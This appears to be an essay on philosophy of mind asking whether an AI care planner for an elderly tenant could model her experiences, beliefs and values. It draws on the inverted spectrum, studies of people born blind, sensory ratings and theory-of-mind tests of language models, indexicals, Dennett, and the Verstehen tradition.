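*Structuralists about experience* accept that experiences have phenomenal character but think it is nothing beyond structure. On their view, a quality's similarities to other qualities determine which quality it is. Seeing red, for example, is having the experience that is closer to orange than to green, and so on for every other shade. If they are right, an outsider who knew all the similarities would know what red is like. The care planner could also capture the tenant's ache by representing how it compares with everything else she feels. The ache might be closer to toothache than to cramp, for example.

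### The inverted spectrum

The structuralists are wrong if someone could see green where everyone else sees red, and red where everyone else sees green, yet still use colour words normally and agree with everybody about which colours are alike. That person's experiences would differ from other people's even though the similarities between colours would be the same.

A lot depends on how lopsided the space is. Put four hues at the corners of a square, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue. There are eight ways to turn or flip a square without changing any of the distances between its corners, and seven of them move at least two of the hues. Any of those seven would be an undetectable inversion. But suppose instead that people judged the differences between the hues like this (the numbers are invented):

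| Pair | Difference |
|---|---|
| Yellow and green | 4 |
| Red and yellow | 5 |
| Green and blue | 6 |
| Blue and red | 7 |
| Red and green | 8 |
| Yellow and blue | 9 |

Someone whose experiences of red and green were swapped would rate the difference between a tomato and a lemon as 4, where everyone else rates it as 5, and an experimenter could detect the discrepancy. Because all six numbers differ, an experimenter could detect any other rearrangement too. Actual human colour space also seems to be asymmetrical. For example, the most vivid yellows are much lighter than the most vivid blues.

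Genji Kawakita and colleagues compared how people and two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judged the similarity of 93 colours. They used an algorithm that searches for the best match between two sets of judgements using only the distances between colours, without labels showing which colour is which. GPT-4's judgements aligned closely with those of people with typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's aligned less closely. So the pattern of similarities is distinctive enough to identify many colours by their position in it, and a language model can reproduce that pattern.

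That success is awkward for structuralists. If GPT-4 has no colour experience, as is usually assumed, then something can have the pattern of similarities without the qualities. Structuralists can answer that the similarities must hold between experiences, but this reply, like answering Newman by naming the relation, assumes what structure alone was supposed to supply.

Also, lopsidedness rules out only rearrangements of the familiar colours. Somebody might still have completely alien colour experiences in the same pattern. *Perceptual Categories Derived from Reid's "Common Sense" Philosophy* reports that everyone with three types of colour receptor puts pure lights in the same order, to within a few nanometres of wavelength, but that this does not imply the lights look the same to everyone. Chalmers goes further and imagines *inverts*, who match us molecule for molecule but have different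 experiences, and *zombies*, who match us and have none. No experiment could detect either. Structuralists have to say that inverts are impossible, which their opponents find about as hard to believe as the illusionists' claim that experiences have no felt qualities to invert.

### What people born blind know about colour

*Aligning sensations* (2026) recounts John Locke's story of a blind man who boasted that he finally understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke used the story to show that definitions cannot give anybody the idea of a colour. Chalmers mentions a real-life counterpart of Mary, Knut Nordby, a sensory biologist who had no colour vision and studied its physiology. People born blind are a less exact match, because they learn about colour mostly from sighted people rather than from physics. Studies of them therefore show what an outsider can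 learn from other people's accounts of experience, but not how much a strictly physical model would capture.

Marmor described results from the 1970s in which people born blind sorted colour names into warm and cool clusters, but varied a lot from person to person. Their concepts of colour seemed less precise and stable than those of sighted people. More recently, *Consensus Paper*, a joint review on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle.

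Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35, to sort the names of 30 common animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The correlation between the blind and sighted groups' piles, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, was high for shape (0.81) and texture (0.77) but much lower for colour (0.35).

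Blind participants did worse on colour than on shape or texture, even though sighted participants found colour far easier to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering what others told them, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings. Colour doesn't depend on kind in that way, yet when blind participants sorted animals into piles by colour, the piles still slightly matched the animals' evolutionary relationships (0.21), while sighted participants' piles did not (0.03).

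The method also misses exceptions. Only the sighted participants put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs in a separate texture group. When ordering animals by size, blind participants as a group produced almost the same ranking as sighted people, but individually they matched a sighted reference group only 50% of the time, compared with 81% for other sighted people. A care planner that reasons from what elderly tenants are generally like could make the same kind of mistake.

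Bedny's laboratory then tested whether blind people understand why things have the colours they do (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*). Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, summarises three experiments with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are commonly yellow, compared with practically all of the sighted ones. But the blind participants understood about as well as the sighted ones why objects have the colours they do. Both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to have the same colour and were less sure about two books. They drew similar distinctions for invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems that its people used for power. Sighted participants could not rely on memory for these objects, because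 nobody had ever seen one.

In a third study, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. Half were objects whose colours serve a purpose, such as a fairy tale book, and half were objects like an instruction manual. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated with each group's at about 0.5.

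The researchers also looked at how much more colourful people thought one item in a matched pair was than the other, such as the fairy tale book and the manual. GPT-4 agreed fairly well with blind participants (0.60), but its correlation with sighted participants (0.23) was too weak to distinguish from chance. When asked about the manual, GPT-4 explained its answer by referring to most of the manuals it had "seen". It had not seen any manuals, which is a reason not to treat a model's talk of experience as evidence that it has experience.

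Blind people share even some associations with colour that sound purely sensory. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind from an early age also thought of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) cite brain-imaging studies suggesting that blind and sighted people's knowledge of objects' colours relies partly on a shared representation. In blind people, this representation was in a region important for language and abstract knowledge, and the studies found no sign of colour in their visual cortex. Blind people can evidently represent a great deal about how colours seem to others without having those experiences.

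### Sensory ratings from language models

Ellie Pavlick, in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), suggests measuring the value of sensory contact. If a text-only model's concepts do not differ measurably from those of a model with sensory contact, there is little basis for saying the contact matters.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found measurable differences between language models and people. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales, with the same instructions that human raters had received. Six scales asked how strongly people experience a thing through each sense. Five asked about actions with parts of the body. The other seven covered matters such as emotional arousal and how easily a word calls up a mental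 image. For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model's ratings were further from individual people's ratings than those people's ratings were from one another. This table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that the model was further away:

| Type of scale | All four models | GPT-4 only |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, imagery and other non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
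| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Only GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, succeeded on any of the sensory and motor scales. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text.

All four models are now old, and a later study suggests that better sensory ratings do not require senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human sensory and motor ratings. The correlation between the model's arrangement of English concepts and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but they also improved the model's representation of movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. Training that presented the information as questions and answers helped much less.

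GPT-4o-mini gained no eyes or hands from this, so human ratings could supply whatever it had lacked. Part of what it learned may have been how people use the rating scale. More importantly, the ratings are people's reports of their own experience. The results are encouraging for mental-state models, but they provide little evidence about what a physical model could do without such reports.

### From what pain is like to how bad it is

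The arguments so far have been about what an experience is like. The council's system needs to know other things about the tenant's hip: what would relieve the pain, whether the pain is bad for her, and how bad. We need a separate argument for each of these before we can conclude, as people often do, that a system which cannot know what pain is like cannot know them either.

The inference about relief is the weakest. What relieves pain is a matter of causes and effects, and Chalmers agrees that structure and dynamics cover those. Mary could learn from inside her room which drugs block which nerve signals, and which of them let people sleep and walk to the shops. A doctor born without the ability to feel pain could treat a hip perfectly well. But a drug that paralyses the muscles stops people wincing and complaining, as a painkiller does, while leaving the pain as it was. A physical model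 could predict everything that both drugs do without identifying which was the painkiller, unless it included information about which brain states go with pain, or unless pain just is a state with a certain causal role, as some physicalists think. With that link, the model could predict which drugs relieve pain.

Whether Mary could deduce that pain is bad depends on what makes it bad. If it is bad because the sufferer wants it to stop, or because it ruins her sleep and keeps her indoors, a detailed enough physical description would contain the relevant facts, at least on the functional understanding of wanting that Chalmers accepts. But if pain is bad because of how it feels, his argument applies to its badness as well. A zombie tenant would limp and complain just as the real one does, and on this view nothing would be bad for it. Mary could not tell from the physical facts alone whether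 a tenant was a zombie.

Even so, Mary could know that pain is bad without deducing it, because people could tell her, just as they tell blind people that school buses are yellow. Most of us would think a person obtuse if they had never felt pain and therefore doubted that it was bad for others. So the inference holds only if a system is confined to physical facts and can't take people's word for things, and only if pain is bad because of how it feels.

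The critics' best case concerns how bad the pain is, though an outsider can learn a good deal about this too. The tenant may say that her hip is worse than her knee, save the strong tablets for the night, and give up a weekly card game to avoid the stairs. The care planner could use these facts to rank her pains and estimate what she would give up to be rid of them. But suppose two tenants both rate their hips at 3 in summer and 6 in winter and behave alike in every way, while one feels all her pains half as intensely as the other. The comparisons within each woman's experience would be the same. If such a difference is possible, behaviour will not reveal it, and physical facts about their brains could reveal it only with a principle that connects brain states to intensity.

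A neighbour with a bad hip could not detect the difference either. She can make a first guess at what a 6 might feel like from her own pain. That may be an advantage, but it can also mislead her, since her hip is not the tenant's and her tolerance may be different. It is an empirical question whether people who have had a condition judge its severity in others better than people who have not, and we cannot settle it with the examples of Mary and the bat. The question is even harder for experiences that change what a person cares about.

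The ratings that Xu and colleagues collected give some reason to think that severity is easier to learn from outside than sensation. GPT-4's ratings of emotional arousal matched individual people's ratings as closely as those matched one another, but this was true on only two of the five scales for bodily action. What people write seems to show how strongly something affects people in general. However, the raters judged single words, and the council needs to know about one woman's hip on a wet night in January.

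## Points of view and mental states in a physical model

Apart from what the tenant's ache feels like, a complete physical model might miss her point of view in two ways. It might lack her grasp of her own place in the world, which she expresses with words like "I" and "my house". Or it might describe her in such fine physical detail that it never mentions her beliefs and aims. People often confuse these problems, but an outsider can do much more to capture her beliefs and aims than her first-person position.

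### The shopper and the two gods

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry went round the counter. Eventually he realised that he himself was the shopper, and stopped to rearrange the sack in his own cart.

Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was right. He stopped because he came to believe "I am making a mess", and no other description of him can replace the "I". Coming to believe that John Perry was making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, which brings the "I" back. A true belief about the right man isn't enough either. If there had been mirrors at the ends of the counter, he might have seen himself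 without realizing it, pointed, and said "he is making a mess", and that belief would have made him speed up.

Words like "I", "now" and "this" are *indexicals*, terms whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where. A professor who has known all morning that a meeting starts at noon stays in his chair until he comes to believe that it starts now. Perry calls indexicals essential in cases like this because without them we cannot explain what the person does.

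In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is.

More facts would not help the god work out which place he occupies. Suppose he starts with three possible worlds, each containing two gods, so he might occupy any of six places. Each fact he learns about the world rules out whole worlds, which removes places two at a time. When only the real world is left, he knows every fact about it but still has two places to choose between. Lewis concludes that the god needs to ascribe a property to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain, and that knowing this is not knowing a proposition. Lewis calls this knowledge *de se*, or "of oneself".

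Lewis suggests that the gods may be stuck because they see every part of their world equally well, so no view of it is distinctively theirs. Most of us do have a view of our own. Lewis illustrates this with another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library at Stanford who reads both his own biography and a detailed account of the building. Lingens cannot work out where he is from the books alone. But he can also see his surroundings, and if he concludes from the books that only one person in the world is in that situation, he can work out who he is.

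A care planner could have a similar problem. It might have perfect plans of every house in the town but not know which house's heater it controlled. It could find out by switching the heater on and seeing which sensor warmed up. None of this depends on whether the planner feels anything, so the limit Perry and Lewis found differs from the one Nagel described in his bat example.

Their examples show a limit on locating oneself, but an outsider can still represent where somebody else is. Perry imagines giving a true-or-false exam to campers lost in different parts of a wilderness. We can expect everyone who wants to go home and marks "This is Gilmore Lake" as true to take the path the guidebook recommends from Gilmore Lake, even if they are at a different lake. The examiner can predict this without being lost. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, and anyone can be in the state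 of thinking "I am making a mess", but only Perry can have the belief about Perry by being in that state.

The same goes for the tenant. The council might write to her about an inspection at 14 Mill Lane when she thinks number 14 is next door. A planner could record that she knows about the inspection but does not realise the house is hers, and predict that she will be out when the inspector calls. The planner cannot think "that is my house" about her house, but it can make this prediction without that thought, provided it has a variable for where she thinks she is.

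Some philosophers draw the stronger conclusion that there are propositions only one person can grasp, so nobody else could believe exactly what Perry believed when he stopped. Perry admits he has no conclusive argument against this view, but he believes in a single shared world and does not think indexicals force him to give up that belief. Patrick Grim uses the same kind of example to argue that no being could be omniscient, since no other being could know what I know about myself. Torre replies in *De Se Knowledge and the Possibility of an Omniscient Being* that Lewis's theory allows two senses in which someone else can know this, one of which leaves room for omniscience.

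Sceptics argue instead that first-person beliefs are not special, because the same puzzles arise for beliefs about any particular thing. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are essential indexicals, at least in the sense he originally meant. If the sceptics are right, the problem for the care planner is even smaller. If Perry is right, the care planner lacks the ability to be the tenant, but everyone at the council lacks it too.

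### What the Martians miss

The worry about levels of description is more serious for a physical model. Daniel Dennett spent much of his career on it. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we work out what it is made of and what is acting on it, then apply the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we ignore the materials and assume the thing will do what its designer intended. Almost anybody can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

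When we take the *intentional stance* toward a system, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to learn, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. For Dennett, to have beliefs is just to be a system about which this strategy yields many reliable predictions. A lectern does not qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already expect.

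Robert Nozick raised an objection that Dennett turned into a story. In it, Martians can predict everything people do from the physical stance alone. They see a stock exchange as a cloud of particles, and they know days in advance which ink marks will appear on the closing-price tape. If they never need to mention our beliefs, perhaps beliefs are only an aid for less capable observers.

Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something perfectly objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have ordered the shares with countless other movements, or somebody else could have ordered them, and the market would have gone on the same way. Martians who do not see that these movements are interchangeable have overlooked a real pattern.

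He then has a Martian and a human compete as they watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. This success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating a vast number of interactions, including those that slow the car at a junction five miles away and prevent a crash.

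Dennett admits that the story has a flaw. The Martian is competing with the human, so it must already think of her as wanting to win and believing her own prediction. He concludes that the Martians might not apply these concepts to us but must have them, because anyone who theorises and communicates has to see themselves as having beliefs and desires. This argument does not obviously apply to a world model, which makes predictions without communicating with anyone. It is stronger for a planner that phones the tenant to find out what she knows.

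The Martians can predict everything, but they miss what different cases have in common. They could work out what would have happened otherwise by moving some particles and calculating again, but each case would need a fresh calculation. The tenant might refuse the flat by telephone, by letter or by pretending to be out. The Martians would need three long, unrelated predictions to cover these cases, while her neighbour would need only the short prediction that she will say no. No council will ever track the particles in a tenant, so a care planner has to find the short prediction or make no prediction at all.

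*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses the length of descriptions to determine when a pattern is real. For example, a picture made of ten rows of ninety black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, with a few misprints, sending the rule and a list of the exceptions takes fewer bits. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, so nine misprints take 90 bits. If the rule takes another 60 (an invented figure), the whole description takes 150 bits. The saving shrinks as the number of misprints grows, and there is none in a picture of pure noise.

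Dennett holds that a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than dot by dot, whether or not anyone has found the shorter description. On this view, "She wants to stay near her neighbour" would describe a real pattern if it allowed a shorter description of what the tenant says and does. Dennett's position lies between those of Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs must be structures in the brain, and Paul Churchland, who denied that there are any beliefs.

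On Dennett's view, there can be a limit to how precisely anyone can understand a particular person. People are forgetful and inconsistent, so no interpretation of them fits perfectly. Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations of someone might do about equally well, and that in some cases there is no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires the person has. If the tenant is ambivalent about the flat, there may be nothing more for the planner to discover.

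### Six hundred and forty-one dominoes

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) make a related argument against treating a world model as sufficient for human-level understanding. They take their main example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up shortly after they fall. Chains of these dominoes can split, join and loop, so a builder could arrange them to test whether a number is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself).

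To test whether 641 is prime, the operator lays 641 dominoes end to end in an input stretch and tips the first one over. The falling dominoes test possible divisors one after another. If one divides 641, a signal runs down a "divisor stretch", and if none does, a signal runs down a "prime stretch".

With 641, the dominoes in the divisor stretch never fall because 641 is prime. This is a better explanation than we would get from a world model that tracked each domino, where a given domino stayed up because its neighbours did, they stayed up because theirs did, and so on, back to the unhelpful statement that nothing the first domino set off ever reached this one. Knowing that primality is the reason also lets us predict that the stretch would stay up with 643 dominoes, since 643 is prime, and fall with 642, which is not. The same explanation would hold for a computer made of water pipes.

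Gupta and Pruthi call it circular to defend world models by adding "641 is prime" to the model as one more state, connected to the states of the dominoes. They summarise this defence as "world models can capture understanding if we put understanding into the states". They think it would leave the idea of a world model empty. If a state can be anything, including a mathematical property or somebody's motive, then no failure could count against the claim that world models are enough, because a defender could always add another state.

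This is a good answer to someone defending a general theory of understanding, but a weaker objection to a claim about a particular system. Suppose that a network trained only on falling dominoes developed an internal quantity that was high for primes and low for other numbers. Researchers could check whether this pattern held for numbers outside the training data, and whether changing the quantity changed the network's predictions. The network could fail either test. Gupta and Pruthi themselves say that AI models may well come to understand things, though perhaps in ways that have little to do with world models.

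The same applies to adding "she wants to stay near her neighbour" to the care planner. If the council's staff type it in, they are the ones who understood her, and the planner has only stored the result. The circularity objection fails if the planner infers this from the evidence and uses it to predict what she will do next. In both cases, the planner has a mental-state model.

Gupta and Pruthi's third example, which they take from Karl Popper, is closer to the tenant's case. Niels Bohr proposed in 1913 that electrons jump between fixed orbits. A student could picture the jumps perfectly and still find the theory arbitrary until someone explained that Bohr was trying to account for the sharp lines in the light atoms give off. For Popper, understanding a theory means understanding the problem it was meant to solve. The tenant's refusals may also look arbitrary to someone who doesn't know what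 problem they solve for her.

### A test for agents

A physical description of a system does not include its aims, but experiments may be able to detect them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The test is to change the effects of the system's actions, let the system learn of the change, and see whether it adapts.

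| System | Change | Response | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | The pipe is wider | Stays as it was | No |
| Person with a heater | The heater now cools the room | Stops switching it on when she is cold | Yes |
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | Keeps switching it on when the room is cold | No |
| Thermostat and its designers | The designers learn that the heater cools | They build a different thermostat | Yes |

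The rock may fit the pipe as well as any plug an engineer could make, but it fits by accident. The thermostat behaves as it does for a reason that comes from the people who made it. Kenton and colleagues think this is typical of simple agents, which get much of their direction from the process that created them. Dennett jokingly grants the thermostat a few beliefs, but points out that the same device could just as easily control the water level in a tank. Its states become hard to interpret as being about anything but heat only as it gains more ways of sensing the room and acting on it.

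A small example in the paper shows how the test works with numbers. A mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The ice underfoot lets it go where it intends 75% of the time and sends it the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

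going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

so it should go right. Now the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn this will start going left. It should also go left if the cheese stays put but the ice changes so that it usually sends the mouse the wrong way. From results like these, an algorithm can work out which variable is a decision and which outcome the decision is meant to bring about. A change in a single trial would show nothing, because the mouse would have no chance to learn about it.

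This is encouraging for physical models, because the definition does not mention feelings and treats awareness as having had the opportunity to learn. The care planner might detect that the tenant opens her kitchen window at six every evening, which makes the damp worse. She might want fresh air or to hear her neighbour come home. If the council fitted a good extractor fan and she kept opening the window, fresh air would become a less likely explanation. If her neighbour started coming home at eight and she began opening the window at eight, the planner would have learned something about her wants from purely physical events.

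However, somebody must first specify the method's variables and how to measure and change them. The method can identify opening the window as a decision only if "window open" is already one of the variables. If it were given only a list of particle positions, it would have the Martians' problem. The experiments would also be intrusive, since the council can hardly rearrange a woman's street to see how she reacts. And they would show what she was aiming at, which is not always good for her.

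### Would a physical model find minds anyway?

Dennett's patterns help explain why a model trained to predict people might acquire variables for beliefs and aims that no developer planned. Such variables shorten the description of what people do, and a model with limited capacity could not predict people as the Martians do, by calculating the motion of every particle.

But the incentive may be weaker than it looks, because people's beliefs about ordinary things are usually true. Somebody who wants a cup usually goes to where the cup is, so a model that tracks only the cup will predict her nearly as well as one that also tracks where she thinks it is. If she is mistaken on two occasions in a hundred, the simpler model will still be right about the other ninety-eight, and training may never lead it to track her beliefs.

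Psychologists designed *false-belief tests* around such cases. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally still thinks the marble is there. Anyone who tracks only the marble will say the box. Most three-year-olds say the box, and most five-year-olds get it right. The ability to work out what others believe, want and intend is called *theory of mind*.

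One of the experiments closest to the strict question used no language. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict how simulated agents would move around a grid, using only observations of their behaviour. The agents had favourite objects and could see only part of the grid. In a version of Sally's test, the objects sometimes changed places while an agent was busy elsewhere. When this happened out of the agent's sight, the network predicted that the agent would go to where its favourite object had been.

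So training on behaviour alone can produce something that works like a variable for what an agent believes. The result has two weaknesses as evidence about people. First, the researchers designed the network with separate components for an agent's general character and its current mental state, so it didn't have to learn that division from behaviour. Second, an agent that wants one of a few coloured squares is much simpler than a woman who may not know why she wants to stay in her house.

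### False beliefs and language models

Most research on theory of mind in AI concerns language models, whose training text probably includes many retellings of Sally's story. Their scores are little evidence about physical models, but we can learn from them how much a correct answer proves.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2024) tested language models on 40 newly written false-belief tasks. A model got credit for a task only if it also answered correctly about matching stories in which the character was not mistaken. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as well as six-year-olds did in earlier studies.

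Language models that do well on such stories can fail after small changes to them. Ullman (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* with a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, so she should believe the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam thought it contained chocolate, even though she could now see the popcorn. The model seems to have recognised the kind of story without working out what Sam could see.

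A later test, *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), found a failure that matters more for giving advice. In one of its short stories, Mary picks up a can of crisps, not knowing they have gone mouldy, and walks to the till. The researchers asked whether she knew about the mould, what she would do next, and, once she had paid, whether that was reasonable. GPT-4o was almost always right about what the characters knew, but it correctly predicted what they would do only 49.5% of the time and correctly judged whether they had acted reasonably only 15.3% of the time. When the researchers reminded it of its own answer about what the character knew and prompted it to reason about the character's state of mind, the figures rose to 93.5% and 94.7%.

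GPT-4o evidently had the information about Mary's beliefs but used it only when prompted. A care planner with the same fault could correctly state that the tenant had never heard about the ground-floor flat's new heating, and then treat her refusal as unreasonable because the flat was warm. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but they do show that a model can represent a belief without using it.

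Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama 3 models handle simple stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink and may not see what the other does. They copied internal states from the model's processing of one story into its processing of another and recorded how the answers changed. The model appears to tag each character, container and drink by its order in the story. When asked what a character believes, it uses the tags to look up the right drink. If the story states that one character can see the other, the model creates another tag and uses it to update what the observer believes.

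This is better evidence than a test score, because the researchers changed the internal states and the answers changed with them. It is also better than decoding alone, which cannot show that a model uses the information. But the mechanism only keeps a record of who did what and who could see it, in stories with a fixed format.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Encode Theory-of-Mind*, give a reason not to read too much into findings of this kind. They identified a tiny set of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, that mattered for theory-of-mind tasks. Disturbing as little as 0.001% of the parameters made the model noticeably worse at those tasks, and also worse at keeping track of where things were in a text and at understanding language generally. This suggests that models answer questions about minds partly with general machinery for following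 a text, and not with a separate faculty for understanding people.

*AI and World Models* argues that a world model meant to guard against harmful actions must explicitly include the social and mental worlds, since many of the harms occur there. Beliefs are probably the easiest mental states to get right. Readers of a story about Sally know where the marble is and what she has seen, so they can check a model's answer about what she believes. It is harder to check a model's account of what the tenant would miss if she moved, because nobody has written it down and she may not be able to say it herself.

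## Understanding reasons and values that people cannot state

Anyone who wants to understand why the tenant turns down a dry flat will ask what she sees in the damp house, whereas an astronomer can explain an eclipse without asking what the moon was trying to do. A long tradition in history and the social sciences holds that answering the question about the tenant takes a special kind of understanding, often called *Verstehen* (German for "understanding").

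### Understanding from within

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) traces the tradition back to Giambattista Vico, who thought in the early eighteenth century that people have a special insight into what other people make or do, because they can enter other minds through imagination. Wilhelm Dilthey, the tradition's most celebrated advocate, held that we understand an episode in someone's life when we see what part it plays in realising their basic values. R. G. Collingwood held that historians have to rethink the thoughts behind events. In his example, someone could record that Caesar crossed the river Rubicon with some of his men, but they wouldn't understand the crossing until they grasped that he was defying the law of the Republic.

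The tradition accepts that an outsider can model a person's mind. A skilled psychologist might work out exactly how Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears depended on one another, and so have an excellent mental-state model of him. But on this view the psychologist would still not understand how the world looked to Lincoln.

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, was more cautious. He agreed that sociologists should look for the meaning of what people do, but he denied that one has to be Caesar to understand Caesar. A man chopping wood may be earning a wage, stocking up for the winter or working off a rage. Each interpretation makes sense of the chopping, but Weber considered each only a hypothesis until there is evidence that it gives the man's actual motive. Turner (2019), in *Verstehen Naturalized*, argues that Weber and his contemporary Georg Simmel described Verstehen as a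 natural process, in which people rely on social types, rules of thumb and patterns that they recognise in social situations. If that is all Verstehen involves, there is no obvious reason a machine could not do it.

Critics also doubt that imagination is reliable. A council officer who pictures herself at 79 in a damp house may picture herself wanting to leave. Even if she did relive the tenant's experience, she might not be able to explain it, since people often cannot explain their own. Critical theorists add that the person may be unaware of the important causes. The tenant may cling to the house partly because thirty years of bad offers have taught her to distrust the council. Hans-Georg Gadamer argued that nobody can leave their own outlook behind, so the officer can at best let the tenant's idea of a home broaden her own.

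### Simulation and theory

Philosophers of mind reopened the question in the 1980s by arguing about how we know what other people think and want. According to the *theory theory*, we rely on general knowledge about minds, much of it unspoken, such as the knowledge that people usually try to get what they want if they think they know how. According to the *simulation theory*, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed independently in 1986 and Alvin Goldman developed soon afterwards, we use our own minds as a model. To predict what the tenant will do, her neighbour pretends to have the tenant's beliefs and wants, uses her own decision-making to reach a decision without acting on it, and expects the tenant to decide the same way.

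Goldman borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two men reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns his flight left on time, and the other learns his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. Nearly everybody says the second man will be more upset. Goldman thought these people probably imagine being each man in turn, and he doubted that they all know a psychological law about near misses.

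Heal's argument is harder to answer. Almost any fact can bear on a decision, and nobody has a theory of which facts bear on which decisions. To work out what the tenant will conclude about the flat, we have to think about the flat ourselves and trust that she will find the same things relevant. That trust may be misplaced. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols pointed out that people make systematic mistakes about how others will choose, which would be less likely if they were running the same decision-making process as the people they are predicting. Many philosophers now think that we use both methods.

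A care planner could use both as well. In the standard design that Oh described, the world model is separate from the goals, so the planner could replace the council's goals with the tenant's and see what it would choose. That would be a limited form of simulation, with no feelings involved. But the planner would first need some idea of the tenant's goals, and it has no wants of its own to help it guess them.

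### Seeing what is good about it

Stephen Grimm (2016) sees more in common between science and history than most of the Verstehen tradition does. In *Why Study History*, he argues that scientists understand a cell or a volcano by grasping its structure, meaning how its parts depend on one another. He says historians do the same when they see that Alexander the Great's invasion of India depended on his desire to reach the outer ocean and his belief that the invasion would get him there.

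In another paper from the same year, Grimm argues that understanding people can also take "understanding-as-taking-to-be-good". *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves* (Morales-Carbonell, 2021) discusses Grimm's example of someone devoted to collecting saucers of mud. We might know all the collector's beliefs and desires, see that they fit together, and even simulate him well enough to predict what he will do. We would still be baffled, because we could not see how anyone might find saucers of mud worth wanting. Grimm concludes that we need to see a person's goal as desirable or worth choosing, and that grasping structure does not give us this.

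Morales-Carbonell replies that it often does. Suppose we want to know whether Sven could find chocolate desirable. We can look at what he has eaten before, look at his sister, who likes the same sweets, or imagine him eating it. The first two methods rely on desires we have already recognised in somebody, so we probably need imagination at some point. But to imagine Sven wanting chocolate, we have to grasp the situation that makes it desirable to him, including what is available and whether chocolate has ever made him ill. When we ask whether we could want something ourselves, we use the same methods on a more specific situation, with ourselves at the centre.

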